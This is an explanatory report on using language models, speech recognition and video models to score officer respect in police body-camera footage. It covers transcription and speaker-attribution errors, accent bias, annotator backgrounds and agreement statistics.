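# Using language models to rate officer respect in police body-camera footage

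## What it means to code a police stop for respect

Coding a police stop for respect means using a stated rule to give it a label or a number for how respectfully the officer behaved. The footage comes from body-worn cameras, which sit on officers' uniforms and record video and sound of their encounters with the public. Until about a decade ago, people did all of this coding, slowly and on small samples. Researchers have since built software that works from transcripts. The newest versions use large language models (LLMs), which have learned from large amounts of text and can follow written instructions, rate a transcript and explain the rating. A respect score is the number given to one remark or one stop, or the average over many stops. Most of the evidence about these scores comes from traffic stops in the United States.

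### Footage that almost nobody watches

In 2016, 47% of American police departments had body cameras. *Adopting and Implementing Body-Worn Cameras* (Henry, Rojek and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 survey in which 91.6% of the 699 agencies that replied had them. The true share may be lower, since only 28% of the agencies surveyed replied and those without cameras had less reason to.

Most agencies require officers with body cameras to record traffic stops, arrests and searches. But some states set no uniform standard, and some departments leave the choice to the officer, according to *The Past, Present, and Future of Police Body Cameras*, a review by the R Street Institute, a think tank. An archive of footage is therefore an incomplete record of what the police did, and a stop that nobody recorded cannot get a score.

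Body-camera recordings usually go unused unless someone files a complaint or a case goes to trial. "It's almost never used for anything," the political scientist Benjamin Graham told Scientific American for *AI Analysis of Body Camera Videos Offers a Data-Driven Approach*.

The main reason is the volume of video. *Stanford Study of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (Denerstein, 2026), a court filing that contains a study by Stanford-affiliated researchers, reports that New York's police recorded about 4.7 million videos of investigative encounters (those in which officers question or detain someone) in 2023. Mylan Denerstein is the monitor a federal court appointed to oversee the department after finding its street stops unconstitutional. The monitor's team audits about 575 encounters a quarter, or 2,300 a year. Encounters in one of the study's samples had about two videos each on average. At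 that rate, the audits cover roughly one video in a thousand.

A few hundred stops drawn at random give a decent estimate of how a department's officers behave on average, so some purposes don't require reviewing every stop. Random samples work poorly for rare events and small groups. For an earlier study, retired judges reviewed roughly 2,000 New York encounters. Officers had logged some of these as low-level, meaning that the person was free to leave, but the judges found that officers had in fact detained someone in 3% of them. A random sample of 225 low-level encounters would contain about seven such cases, too few to say much about any one precinct or racial group. The case for automation is strongest for studying rare events and small groups, and weaker for estimating a citywide average.

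In the survey by Henry and colleagues, 13.6% of agencies had explored software that uses AI to review footage, but only 3% (20 agencies) had adopted it.

### Procedural justice, and why researchers chose respect

Researchers chose to measure respect because of procedural justice, the theory that people judge an authority by how fairly it treats them, and not only by whether they get the outcome they want. For example, a driver who gets a ticket may still think the officer acted properly.

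The theory has several parts. Dolly (2026), in *Multi-Modal Analysis of Body-Worn Camera Recordings*, a study for the National Policing Institute, had people rate videos on four of them:

- respect, or treating the person with courtesy and dignity;
- neutrality, or deciding by the rules and not by who the person is;
- participation, or giving the person a chance to speak;
- trust, or showing that one's motives are sound.

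Departments have traditionally counted events such as arrests, tickets, complaints and uses of force. According to Dolly's figures, officers use force in roughly 1–3% of encounters, so counting those cases doesn't measure how officers handle the rest.

Researchers code for respect rather than one of the other three partly because of evidence that it matters. *The Subjectivity of Respect in Police Traffic Stops* (Golazizian, Rahmati and colleagues, 2026), which presents a model built for Los Angeles, cites a long line of research tying respect during stops to public trust and to the perceived legitimacy of the police. The team's own surveys and interviews in the city were consistent with this. Respect is presumably also more convenient to code, because much of an officer's respect or disrespect is in the words, which a transcript keeps. Neutrality is harder to see in a single recording, since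 it depends on how the same officer treats other people in similar situations, and motives are not on the recording at all.

A respect score, however, does not measure whether a stop was lawful. An officer can be courteous throughout with no legal grounds to detain anyone, or curt while acting within the law. The Stanford-affiliated team in New York studied legality, using models to estimate whether an encounter sounded like a detention, regardless of the officer's manners.

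### How people did it before

The established way to measure such things is systematic social observation, in which trained people record specified behaviours in police encounters. The sociologist Albert Reiss developed it for police research in the 1960s. *Systematic Observation of Public Police* (Mastrofski, Parks and colleagues, 1998) describes the method and gives respect as one of its first examples. To record whether an officer was respectful to a complainant, researchers must define "respectful" so that others watching the same scene would record it the same way. They also judge the officer's behaviour directly rather than relying on the officer's account.

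In their largest project, observers rode with patrol officers for full eight-hour shifts and took brief notes. Afterwards they wrote a narrative of the shift, often 15 to 20 single-spaced pages, and answered a long computer questionnaire about each encounter. To count as an encounter, an interaction had to include at least a minute of talk, three verbal exchanges, or physical contact. Supervisors then compared the narrative with the coded answers and sent discrepancies back.

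Entering all this data took a day or more per shift, so a full-time observer managed two to two and a half shifts a week. Salaries alone came to about $280 a ride in 1996. Mastrofski and colleagues concluded that the method suits special studies better than routine monitoring.

They also acknowledged that observers agree less readily on whether one person showed disrespect to another than on whether an officer handcuffed someone. Cues about disrespect conflict, and individuals and cultures interpret them differently. Their remedy was explicit criteria and a lot of practice.

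McCluskey (2019) still used in-person observation, comparing procedural justice in Los Angeles before and after body cameras arrived. Other studies used recordings. In *Procedural Justice in Police Action* (Worden and McLean, 2017), observers coded 411 encounters recorded by in-car cameras in Schenectady, New York, and the citizens involved had answered a survey about the same encounters. In *Systematic Social Observation of Police-Citizen Encounters*, Worden, Holladay and colleagues (2025) used body-camera recordings of 2,071 encounters in Albany to test, among other things, how far observers agreed and whether an observer's own characteristics and outlook affected the coding.

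With recordings, observers don't have to ride along with officers and can rewatch a stop, but coding is still slow. Dolly cites an estimate that hand-coding about 500 videos took more than 2,000 hours, or about four hours per video. Dallas patrol officers recorded about 200,000 videos a month in 2023. At that pace, coding each month's videos would take nearly 5,000 people working full time.

### One exchange, one number, one reason

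In this invented stop, an officer walks up to a car window and says, "License and registration." The driver asks why he pulled her over. "I'll get to that," he says. She starts to explain that she is late to pick up her son, and he talks over her, saying, "Ma'am, the documents." A few minutes later he comes back, tells her that her left brake light is out, and gives her a warning. "Get that fixed when you can," he says. "You're free to go. Drive safe."

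Golazizian and colleagues rate respect on a five-point scale from 1 (very disrespectful) to 5 (very respectful), with 3 as neutral. They also wrote a rubric, a checklist of acts that people tend to mention when they explain such ratings. The disrespectful acts include opening with an order, failing to introduce oneself and interrupting, and this officer did all three. He also did two of the acts listed as respectful: he explained the reason for the stop and made clear that the driver could leave.

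An annotator, a person who rates recordings or transcripts to supply data for a model, might give the officer a 3. The rationale, a short written explanation of the rating, might say, "He opened with an order and cut her off, but he did explain the stop and let her go politely." Another annotator might give a 2 because they think a driver should not have to wait to learn why an officer stopped her. A third might see a routine stop that ended in a friendly warning and give a 4. All three heard the same words but differ on how much each act matters.

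The rationale is useful here because a 3 could also describe a stop in which the officer was flat and businesslike throughout, with nothing to praise or criticize. Both stops would get the same score, but a trainer would want to give the two officers quite different feedback.

Under the Los Angeles prompt, an LLM rates the whole stop from 1 to 5 and gives a rationale of one to three sentences, based only on the transcript. The model learns from what people wrote about other stops. Key reports in *How researchers are learning what makes police stops feel respectful* that people have rated about 1,000 Los Angeles stops, and that the plan is for software to analyse roughly 30,000. When the model gives a stop a 3, it is predicting what an annotator would have said, and it has no other way to tell whether the driver was in fact treated well.

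### Reliability, validity and measurement bias

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent measurements of the same encounter agree. It is a sign of reliability if two annotators both give the brake-light stop a 3, or if one model gives it a 3 on Monday and again on Friday. Disagreement about respect may mean that someone was careless or that the instructions were vague. But it may also mean that people with different experiences of the police see the stop differently, in which case forcing them to agree would throw away information.

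Validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. A program that counted "sir" and "ma'am" would be perfectly reliable, because it would give the same transcript the same score every time. But it would raise our officer's score for the "ma'am" he used to cut the driver off. To test validity, one must compare the score with something else, such as the driver's own account, a trained observer's coding, or the judgment of people from the community. These may differ. Golazizian and colleagues reject the idea of a single true answer, so anyone who claims that their kind of model is valid has to specify whose view it matches.

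Measurement bias is a systematic error in the score that differs between groups whose treatment or conduct was the same. Suppose officers say the same polite things to two groups of drivers, but the transcription software garbles them more often in one group's stops. That group's stops would then look less respectful than they were. If officers really do speak less respectfully to Black drivers, a sound measure should show a gap in scores, and that gap is not measurement bias. A real disparity and a biased measure can produce the same gap, so the scores alone are not enough to tell them apart.

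### Three uses of a score

People want respect scores for at least three purposes: to describe a department, to choose footage for a person to review, and to judge one officer. Evidence that is good enough for one purpose may be far from enough for another.

Respect ratings can be used to describe a department's stops as a whole. A Stanford team's 2017 study of Oakland, for example, compared how respectfully officers spoke to Black and white drivers on average. Averaging reduces random error but not systematic error. If, hypothetically, a model's rating of a single stop were typically off by 0.6 points, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, most of that error would cancel over 900 stops, and the model's errors would shift the average by only about 0.02 points (0.6 divided by the square root of 900). But if the model rated one group's stops 0.2 points too low, that group's average would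 be 0.2 points too low however many stops were included. Anyone describing a department therefore needs a representative set of recordings and good evidence against measurement bias more than high accuracy on each stop.

When a department or monitor uses scores to choose footage for review, a person watches the recordings with the worst scores, and the ranking is useful if those contain more real problems than a random draw would. The New York study provides evidence on this, though for undocumented detentions rather than respect. If the monitor's reviewers had started with the quarter of their audit sample that the models rated most likely to be stops, they would have found over half of the cases that the full audit identified, at least twice as many as expected by chance. A sizeable share of the cases, possibly close to half, were in lower-ranked footage, so a reviewer who watched only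 the top of the list would miss them. A false alarm takes some of the reviewer's time, which is tolerable as long as the reviewer actually watches the video and is free to disagree with the model. The study proposes this sort of use, which Denerstein's filing describes as "preserving human oversight at every step".

Judging one officer is the most demanding of the three. With 20 stops instead of 900, the same illustrative error of 0.6 points leaves each officer's average off by about 0.13, so a gap of 0.2 between two such officers is about what chance alone would produce. Officers also face different situations. The Los Angeles rubric has a separate category for circumstances such as threats, hidden hands and shouting, and an officer who works where these are common may score lower for reasons unrelated to manners. Fair comparison requires evidence that the score is accurate for the kind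 of stops that officer makes, and some way for the officer to contest it.

Researchers using the older method deliberately avoided this use. Mastrofski and colleagues refused to tell supervisors or chiefs what observers had seen an officer do, partly for ethical reasons and partly so that officers would behave normally. Top police officials and prosecutors once pressed one of the researchers for observations of misconduct, and the researcher talked them out of a subpoena. Researchers can't withhold body-camera footage in the same way, because the department already holds the recordings and usually knows who made them. Companies now sell software that scores the recordings. Golazizian and colleagues favour analysis with a person involved over automated decisions. A decision about whether to discipline an officer for a single stop can't rely on averaging across many stops, so someone has to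 watch the recording.

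## What the model is given: transcripts, tone of voice and video

Before a model can rate a stop from a transcript, software has to turn the recording's sound into words, separate the voices and decide which one is the officer's. Mistakes in each step carry over into the next, so a respect score can be wrong even when the model that assigns it is very good. According to the Policing Project's *Rethinking Response Part Two*, commercial tools also typically convert audio to text, then search the text for keywords, phrases or sentiments.

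### When the camera starts

*Producing and interpreting body-worn video*, a 2026 policy brief, argues that decisions about capture, selection and system design shape what footage shows, and that many of these decisions leave no trace in it. For example, if an officer turns on the audio after an encounter has begun, the transcript lacks its earliest moments, as the New York study filed by Denerstein notes.

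Those moments matter. Stanford's *Body-Worn Camera Research* describes an analysis of nearly 600 traffic stops in which the officer's first words predicted whether the stop would escalate to a handcuffing, search or arrest. If the officer in the invented brake-light stop had switched on his camera only when he came back with the warning, the recording would include his explanation and "Drive safe" but not the opening order or the interruption. An annotator who would have given the whole stop a 3 might give this part a 5. A late start can also lower an officer's rating by cutting off a greeting and an introduction.

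When several officers attend an encounter, there may be several recordings of it. For part of its data, the New York team used only the lead officer's video because poor automatic transcripts made the recordings hard to combine. That data therefore left out anything a second officer said out of range of the lead officer's camera.

### Turning speech into words

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns recorded speech into text. Researchers usually measure its mistakes by the word error rate. To calculate it, they compare the automatic transcript with a human one, count the wrong, missing and extra words, and divide the total by the number of words in the human transcript.

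The most detailed test on traffic stops is by Field, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Developing Speech Processing Pipelines for Police Accountability*. They had hand-made transcripts of 1,040 vehicle stops by one department. They tested recognisers, including OpenAI's Whisper, both as released and after further training on some of these stops. The best version had a word error rate of about 18% on 20 stops that it had not seen in training. For officers the rate was 12–13%, but for community members it was 44–49%. Drivers are farther from the microphone and tend to speak in a few short bursts, and even human transcribers often marked their speech as unintelligible. (One sentence in the New York appendix puts the higher error rate on officers, apparently by mistake, since it goes on to treat results about officer speech as the more reliable ones.)

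An error rate of 13% is harmless if the errors fall on "uh" and "the". But suppose our officer says, "Your left brake light is out," and wind on the microphone causes the software to write, "All right, get out." The transcript now lacks the reason for the stop, which was one of the two things the officer did well, and contains an order he never gave. Those few wrong words could easily lower his rating from a 3 to a 2, even if the rest of the transcript is correct.

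Speech recognisers can also produce fluent text for speech that nobody can make out. In one recording from the study by Field and colleagues, a speaker said something unintelligible followed by "expired like la– December". The released version of Whisper transcribed this as "The fire started in December." After further training, it correctly marked the unclear part as unintelligible, but both versions transcribed another unclear stretch as "It's going to be a bad traffic." This invented text was hard to detect without the audio because it often looked like something people would say at a stop.

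The New York team compared 341 automatic transcripts with versions that professional transcribers had corrected. The automatic transcripts came from Axon, whose platform the department uses to store footage. Their mean word error rate was 31% and the median was 27%. The transcribers edited the automatic text instead of starting from scratch and found the work very hard, so they may have missed some errors, which would make the true error rate higher.

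These transcription errors seem to make a model's conclusions less accurate. A New York classifier that separates detentions from lower-level encounters was right 87.6% of the time on corrected transcripts and 81.2% of the time on automatic ones. The two sets of transcripts covered different encounters, so some of the difference may come from which videos the transcribers managed to finish, and the classifier estimates legal status rather than respect. Still, the result is fairly direct evidence that better transcription would help.

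Newer recognisers do better, at least on published footage. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) tested four systems on 27 British body-camera recordings totalling 118 minutes. Word error rates ranged from 5.7% for the researchers' own system to 13.7%, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 7.9%. But 24 of the recordings came from news outlets, which presumably favour clips that viewers can follow, and the scoring excluded unintelligible speech. The human reference transcripts also began as Whisper output, which may favour systems whose output resembles Whisper's. The progress is probably real, but we can't use these figures to predict the error rate for footage from an ordinary windy roadside.

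Speech recognisers make more errors in difficult conditions, such as police radio. Chaparala, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Whisper and a newer recogniser, Qwen3-ASR, on radio traffic from Baltimore and Chicago in *Pretrained ASR Pseudo-labeling for Noisy Police Audio*. Without further training, the recognisers had word error rates of 34–44%. A traffic stop should usually be easier to transcribe because radio messages are shorter and full of codes, but body-camera audio has some of the same noise and jargon.

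In the radio study, the recogniser's own confidence (the probability it assigns to the words it produces) did little to identify bad transcripts. A standard confidence cutoff removed less than two hours of audio from each set of about 24 hours, although the transcripts were full of errors. Chaparala and colleagues got better results by asking an LLM whether each transcript was plausible in context. This removed about a third of the audio in most cases and left transcripts with fewer errors, but still many more than a filter with access to the correct transcripts. A plausibility check also misses invented lines that fit the scene.

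### Working out who spoke

Diarization means working out which person spoke which stretch of a recording. Vishnoi, Khurana and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence*, describe a pipeline for body-camera audio that shows how this works:

1. One program finds the stretches that contain speech.
2. Another converts each stretch into a list of numbers that represents the sound of the voice, and groups similar voices together.
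3. Separately, a recogniser writes down the words and records when each one starts and ends.
4. The system gives each word to the speaker whose stretch overlaps with it most in time.

The team found that removing background noise made it easier to tell voices apart (diarization) but could damage the speech cues that the recogniser relies on. So they removed the noise for diarization and only adjusted the volume for transcription. They tested this on just eight recordings, totalling 31 minutes, and four of them did not come from body cameras.

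Overlapping speech is the weak point for a respect score. When an officer talks over a driver, a system that assigns each word to one person can easily get the exchange wrong. Interruption is also one of the things annotators care about. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025), from a project in Rochester, New York, lists identifying speakers during overlapping speech and transcribing noisy encounters with many interruptions as key gaps in its own system.

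In New York, diarization was much worse than transcription. On average, the software assigned about 57% of the speech time to the right speaker and 25% to the wrong one, and missed the other 17%. It also marked speech where the corrected transcript had none, adding up to 28% of the real speech time. The standard measure, which adds the three kinds of error, had a mean of 0.71 and a median of 0.65. The researchers called this performance "largely unusable".

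Recent systems can transcribe almost every word correctly and still be unreliable about who said what. In the British test, the systems gave the wrong speaker role, or no matching line at all, for 28–48% of utterances. The 28% came from the best system, which had a word error rate under 6%.

Suppose that the driver in our stop mutters, "This is ridiculous," after the officer cuts her off. If the software attributes her line to the officer, he seems to have dismissed a mother worried about her son. His score might fall from 3 to 1, although every word in the transcript is correct. An LLM can probably fix some such mistakes from context, since drivers don't ask officers for license and registration, but either of them could have said "This is ridiculous."

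Diarization separates the voices but doesn't identify which one is the officer's. Field and colleagues trained a model to pick out the voice of the officer wearing the camera, and measured how this step affects transcription errors. The best recogniser had a word error rate of 12.8% when people had marked the officer's speech by hand, and 31.5% when software had to find that speech first. Errors where one word replaces another rose by only about two percentage points. Most of the increase came from missing officers' words and from extra words, often because the software mistook someone else near the microphone for the officer.

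The New York team used vocabulary instead of sound to tell officers from civilians. Its classifier learned which words each group tends to use, and was set to label someone an officer only when it was fairly sure. In a check of 100 lines from automatic transcripts, 91% of the lines it labelled as officer speech were correct, but it found only 61% of the officers' lines. That trade-off is reasonable when the aim is to avoid blaming officers for other people's words, but less suitable for rating respect if the missed lines differ from the rest. A classifier that looks for typical police language may tend to miss some of the friendlier things officers say, such as small talk, jokes and apologies.

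Because the speaker labels were so poor, most of the New York analyses ignored them and used all the words in a transcript. Adding speaker names made the team's language models less accurate. Researchers can't ignore the labels when they score respect, because the score rates one of the speakers, the officer.

### Race, dialect and accent

Speech recognisers make more mistakes with some groups of speakers than others. In a 2020 test of five commercial systems, the word error rate for speakers of African American English was roughly double that for white speakers. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, note that the gap was as large when both groups spoke identical phrases. This suggests the systems had trouble mainly with pronunciation rather than unfamiliar words.

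Mojarad and Tang tested how two features of the dialect affected five speech recognisers, using 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers. The features were simplifying final consonants, as in "tes'" for "test", and leaving out "is" or "are", as in "She happy". Simplified consonants mostly led to errors in the word itself, while a missing verb raised the error rate of the whole utterance more. When the two features occurred together, their effects added up but did not multiply. Larger or better-trained versions of a recogniser made fewer errors overall, but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature.

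*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that the gaps won't simply disappear as recognisers improve. It tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, comparing a standard American or British accent in each set with the accent the systems handled worst. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it shrank reliably over time in only two of the eight sets. Most of the minority accents were those of people who had learned English as a second language, so the results are more relevant to immigrant drivers than to African American ones. Using the worst-handled accent also makes the gap larger than it would be for a typical accent.

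*AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) similarly found large gaps between the best and worst accents, even for recognisers with good average results, using 129 hours of role-played service calls in 14 English accents. For American dialects, *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) summarises a study from the Pacific Northwest in which error rates were lowest for white speakers, followed by speakers of African American English, Yakama English and then Chicano English, a dialect that matters for a city like Los Angeles.

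On police footage itself, the evidence is thin. Field and colleagues chose test stops so that half involved Black drivers and half white drivers. These were the word error rates for Whisper:

| Speakers | As released | After training on police stops |
|---|---|---|
| Black community members | 66.5% | 43.6% |
| White community members | 75.1% | 49.1% |
| Black officers | 19.4% | 13.1% |
| White officers | 22.7% | 12.5% |

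The differences by race were not statistically significant, and for drivers they were in the opposite direction from those in the 2020 study. But with only 20 stops, one very noisy recording could change the result for a whole group, so the test can't rule out a substantial racial gap. The New York appendix gives no error rates by race, and Mustafa and Husain did not label the race of the people in their recordings, so neither study shows whether error rates differ by race.

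It is also unclear whether such a gap would raise or lower a respect score. If the software drops a driver's question, an officer who ignored it will seem more respectful than he was. If it garbles the question, the officer's sensible answer may seem dismissive. Transcription errors may also affect the human ratings used to train the model. *Lost in Transcription* (2026), a study of subtitles, found that recognition errors lower people's evaluations of the speaker. None of these studies measured the effect on respect scores for different groups of drivers.

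There is a fairly cheap way to find out. Molloy, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Conducting Reliable Keyword Estimation with Unreliable ASR in Police Audio Data*, wanted to count words in police radio traffic, where Whisper systematically missed police terms such as the numbers in radio codes. They had people transcribe a random sample, measured how far the automatic counts were off in that sample, and subtracted the average error from the count for the whole archive. The same arithmetic should work for average respect scores:

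corrected average = average score from automatic transcripts − average of (automatic score − human-transcript score) in the sample

Suppose a department's stops average 3.4 for respect when the model rates automatic transcripts. In a random sample of those stops, the model's ratings are 0.1 points lower from automatic transcripts than from human ones, so the corrected average is 3.5. Making this correction separately for Black and white drivers would show whether automatic transcription creates or hides a gap in their ratings.

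In Baltimore, with a fifth of the recordings transcribed by hand, the method gave statistically valid estimates for only 56% of police keywords, though this was more than the 43% from automatic transcripts alone or the 27% from the hand-transcribed sample alone. It also corrects only averages, so it can't identify which individual stops the software got wrong.

### What a perfect transcript would miss

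An officer can say "Sir, I need you to step out of the car" in a courteous, bored or contemptuous tone, and the transcript will be the same. For *The Thin Blue Waveform* (2021), the psychologist Nicholas Camp and colleagues played people short clips of officers talking to Black and white men at traffic stops, filtered to hide the words but keep the tone. Listeners heard a less positive tone in the clips directed at Black men, and the study linked exposure to such speech with lower trust in the police.

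Masking the words was a sensible design because listeners could not be reacting to what the officers said. The experiment doesn't show why the tone differed, since the stops themselves may have differed. Still, the Stanford researchers concluded from it and their work on word choice that officers speak differently to people of different races in both wording and tone. A score based only on transcripts would miss any disparity in tone, so equal scores for two groups would not prove that officers treated them equally.

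Transcripts also omit visual information. The New York team's examples are the number of officers, where they stand and whether the person has a clear path to leave. *BodyCam-VQA* (Gupta, Alex and colleagues, 2026) found in early experiments that transcripts left out physical contact, objects in the scene and the participants' appearance. If an officer said "You're fine, just relax" with a hand on his gun, the transcript would make him seem more respectful than he was.

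*A Multi-Perspective Machine Learning Approach to Evaluate Police-Driver Interaction in Los Angeles* proposed tools that would use audio, video and transcripts together, but the Los Angeles respect model described earlier uses only transcripts.

### Adding the picture

Video models have had trouble with even simple facts about police footage. *EgoPolice* (Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test built from body-camera videos that police departments had made public. The test contains 185 hours of footage from Illinois, California, Texas and the District of Columbia, according to Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage*. Thirty-three students labelled clips for actions such as running, handcuffing someone, drawing a weapon or giving medical help.

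The researchers tested 12 models, including versions of Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1. On one-minute clips, accuracy ranged from 11% for the worst model to about 77% for the best ones. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro struggled to recognise a drawn weapon. The researchers attribute the poor results to training on staged, well-lit video, while body-camera footage is blurry and fast-moving. They did not test commercial police products, which may do better or worse.

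These were mostly models from 2025. The British study tested newer ones on a related task, which was to find events such as handcuffing or Taser use and identify when they happened. Its main score, F1, rewards a system for finding real events and penalises it for reporting false ones. A perfect score is 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 60.6 and the researchers' own system 63.1. No system reached 50 on recordings that were mostly shouting or crowd noise. Because the tasks and scoring differ, these numbers don't show whether models have improved since the EgoPolice test. Models newer than those in either test may do better.

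Perhaps more worrying for a respect score, the footage did not adequately support 14–30% of the events the systems reported. If a model wrongly reports that an officer grabbed a driver's arm, it may lower the officer's score. An AI judge made these assessments, but it agreed with human reviewers on 96 of 100 sampled events.

Sound seems to help a model interpret the picture. When Mustafa and Husain removed the speech component from their system, its score for finding events fell from 63.1 to 56.5. The share of unsupported events barely changed, at 13.9% without speech and 13.6% with it, so sound did little to prevent false events in this one system.

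Two systems from September 2026 combine the sources in different ways. In BodyCam-VQA, one model summarises a one-minute clip from the video and transcript. Another model then writes questions about details the summary may have missed, and the first model returns to the video to answer them. In one example, the first summary described a single officer chasing and struggling with a man, and the answers revealed that other officers were present. Gupta and colleagues report that this method gives more accurate and complete descriptions. But they used 359 clips from high-action Chicago incidents, which are not much like a stop for a brake light. Some of the team also work for Axon.

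The other system, OmniEye, gives one model the sound and picture together in 30-second windows. According to *OmniEye* (Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues, 2026), this lets the model flag conflicts between the two, such as shouting while the picture looks calm. When a reviewer asks about the footage, the system must rerun the model on a window before citing it. This makes the answer easier to check, though the model can repeat the same mistake when it is rerun.

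Keita and colleagues ran OmniEye on a sample of 1,000 recordings from the Rochester police. It sorted about 67% of the windows into "boring", 29% into "could be interesting" and 3.5% into "must absolutely watch". If that sorting is accurate, it could cut roughly 120 hours of footage to about five hours of top-priority viewing. It could still miss disrespect, because the top category covers things like force, arrests, weapons and misconduct, and an officer can be contemptuous during a stop that looks routine. OmniEye also samples only one video frame per second, so a quick shove or gesture could fall between frames.

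Neither system rates respect. A model that rated it from audio and video could take account of a sneer or a hand on a gun, but it would also have direct access to the driver's skin colour, clothes and accent. A transcript hides much of that, so researchers would have to check whether adding audio and video made the ratings more accurate or just gave the model new ways to treat drivers differently.

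## Whose judgment of respect the model learns

Researchers can usually settle what someone said by checking the transcript against the recording. They have no independent measure of respect to check a score against, so they compare the model's output with more human ratings of the kind it learned from. If the annotators who supply both sets of ratings are unusually strict, the model's scores will be strict too, and the comparison won't reveal it. The choice of annotators therefore affects what the scores measure.

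### The Los Angeles dataset

The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) gave Golazizian and colleagues access to footage of about 1,000 traffic stops from September 2021 to September 2022. Graham, Alcocer and colleagues (2024), in *Community-Informed AI Models for Police Accountability*, explain that the team sampled stops at random within each month, with half involving a search. This gives a model plenty of tense stops to learn from. But annotators rated officers as less respectful in stops with searches, according to USC Dornsife's *Studying Officer-Driver Interactions Using Bodyworn Camera Footage & AI* (2025), a presentation to the city's police commission. If searches make up less than half of all stops, a plain average over the sample will make the department look less respectful than it is.

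More than 40 annotators worked through the footage in phases:

- **Phase 0:** they corrected the automatic transcripts and speaker labels.
- **Phase 1A:** they tagged the officers, civilians and important objects.
- **Phase 1B:** they recorded the apparent race, gender and age of the people involved.
- **Phase 2A:** they recorded emotions, actions and outcomes, such as whether an officer searched anyone.
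- **Phase 2B:** they rated the respect shown by the officer and the driver every 30 seconds, then gave each an overall rating from 1 to 5 with a written rationale.

The respect model learns from the overall ratings and rationales in the last phase. The annotators watched the video, so a rating may reflect a sneer that the model can't detect because it gets only the transcript. People had also corrected the transcripts, so the text is presumably cleaner than the automatic transcripts the model would have to use on tens of thousands of new stops.

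Annotation took about 13,000 hours and cost roughly $600,000 in wages. The annotators did all of it at LAPD headquarters because the footage could not leave the premises.

For the respect ratings, Golazizian and colleagues sort the annotators into three groups: people with a police background, people with a history of arrest or incarceration, and people with neither.

| Annotators | People | Ratings | Share of ratings | Average for officers | Average for drivers |
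|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-affiliated | 5 | 300 | 22% | 3.69 | 3.97 |
| Neither background | 20 | 872 | 64% | 3.61 | 3.65 |
| Arrested or incarcerated | 2 | 190 | 14% | 4.07 | 4.03 |
| All | 27 | 1,362 | 100% | 3.69 | 3.77 |

The team found some annotators with past arrests through organisations such as Homeboy Industries, which helps people leaving gangs and prison. The LAPD and a university institute referred the annotators with police experience. Everyone took a five-hour training programme and used the same guide, which defined respect but left each person to decide whether an officer's behaviour met the definition. The team also held small training sessions for people of similar backgrounds, so that annotators with opposing views would be less likely to persuade each other.

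Between one and four people rated each video. Graham and colleagues count 295 videos with two or three sets of subjective ratings, so most of the rated videos probably had only one rater.

### How much annotators agree

Krippendorff's alpha is a common measure of how far annotators agree. It compares the disagreement in the ratings with the disagreement one would expect if people had handed out the same ratings at random:

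alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. For a rating scale, one can measure disagreement by the squared difference between two ratings, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap.

Here are two invented annotators rating four stops:

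| Stop | First annotator | Second annotator | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car search | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Brake light | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Speeding | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Expired tags | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The observed disagreement is the average of the last column, 0.5. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference across all 28 possible pairs of the eight pooled ratings. Those squared differences add up to 64, so the average is about 2.29. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.5/2.29, or 0.78.

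*K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) gives the usual convention that an alpha of 0.80 or more is satisfactory, 0.67 to 0.79 supports only tentative conclusions, and anything lower is poor. Agreement between these two annotators is just short of satisfactory, although their ratings never differ by more than a point.

Alpha also depends heavily on which stops people rate. Suppose the same annotators rate four routine stops, and one gives 4, 4, 4, 3 while the other gives 4, 3, 4, 4. They again match on two stops and differ by one point on the other two. But six of the eight ratings are now 4, so chance alone would produce little disagreement, and alpha drops to −0.17. The annotators are as careful as before, but the stops differ less in how respectful the officers were, which is probably a common problem with everyday traffic stops.

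Another limitation of alpha, noted in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, is that it doesn't separate systematic bias from random error. If one annotator gives four stops 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a stricter one gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, alpha is 0.71, even though they rank the stops identically. A researcher could correct for the stricter annotator by adding a point to each of their ratings, but couldn't correct random disagreement this way.

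Graham and colleagues analyzed 813 sets of ratings from the 295 videos that several people had rated. They split the variation in ratings into three parts: differences between videos, differences between annotators' general habits, and the remainder. The share due to videos is a form of intraclass correlation, another common agreement statistic.

Annotators' habits explained little of the variation in ratings for mostly factual items, such as whether officers searched anyone. For subjective items, including respect, they explained a substantial share, and for some of these items that share matched or exceeded the share explained by the videos. So a single person's rating may reflect that person nearly as much as the officer.

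### Does background explain the differences?

Graham and colleagues take this result as a reason to recruit annotators from different backgrounds. The result shows that individuals differ, but a mix of strict and generous annotators would produce the same pattern even if strictness were unrelated to background.

To test whether background matters, Golazizian and colleagues ran a mixed-effects regression. It treats each rating as a sum:

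rating = starting level + effect of the annotator's group + effects of the annotator's race, age and gender + effects of the officer's and driver's apparent traits + the annotator's personal habit + leftover variation

The regression estimates one effect for each group and treats each rater's habits as random variation around it. This is meant to keep one generous rater with hundreds of ratings from making a whole group look generous. The apparent traits include accent, sex and social class, which had their own effects on some ratings.

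With the other factors held constant, police-affiliated annotators and annotators with a history of arrest or incarceration both rated officers higher than annotators with neither background did. The difference was 0.53 points for the police-affiliated annotators, with a confidence interval (roughly the range of effects that fit the data) of 0.14 to 0.91. It was 0.55 points for those with a history of arrest or incarceration, with an interval of 0.21 to 0.90. The annotators' own race, age and gender had no significant effect.

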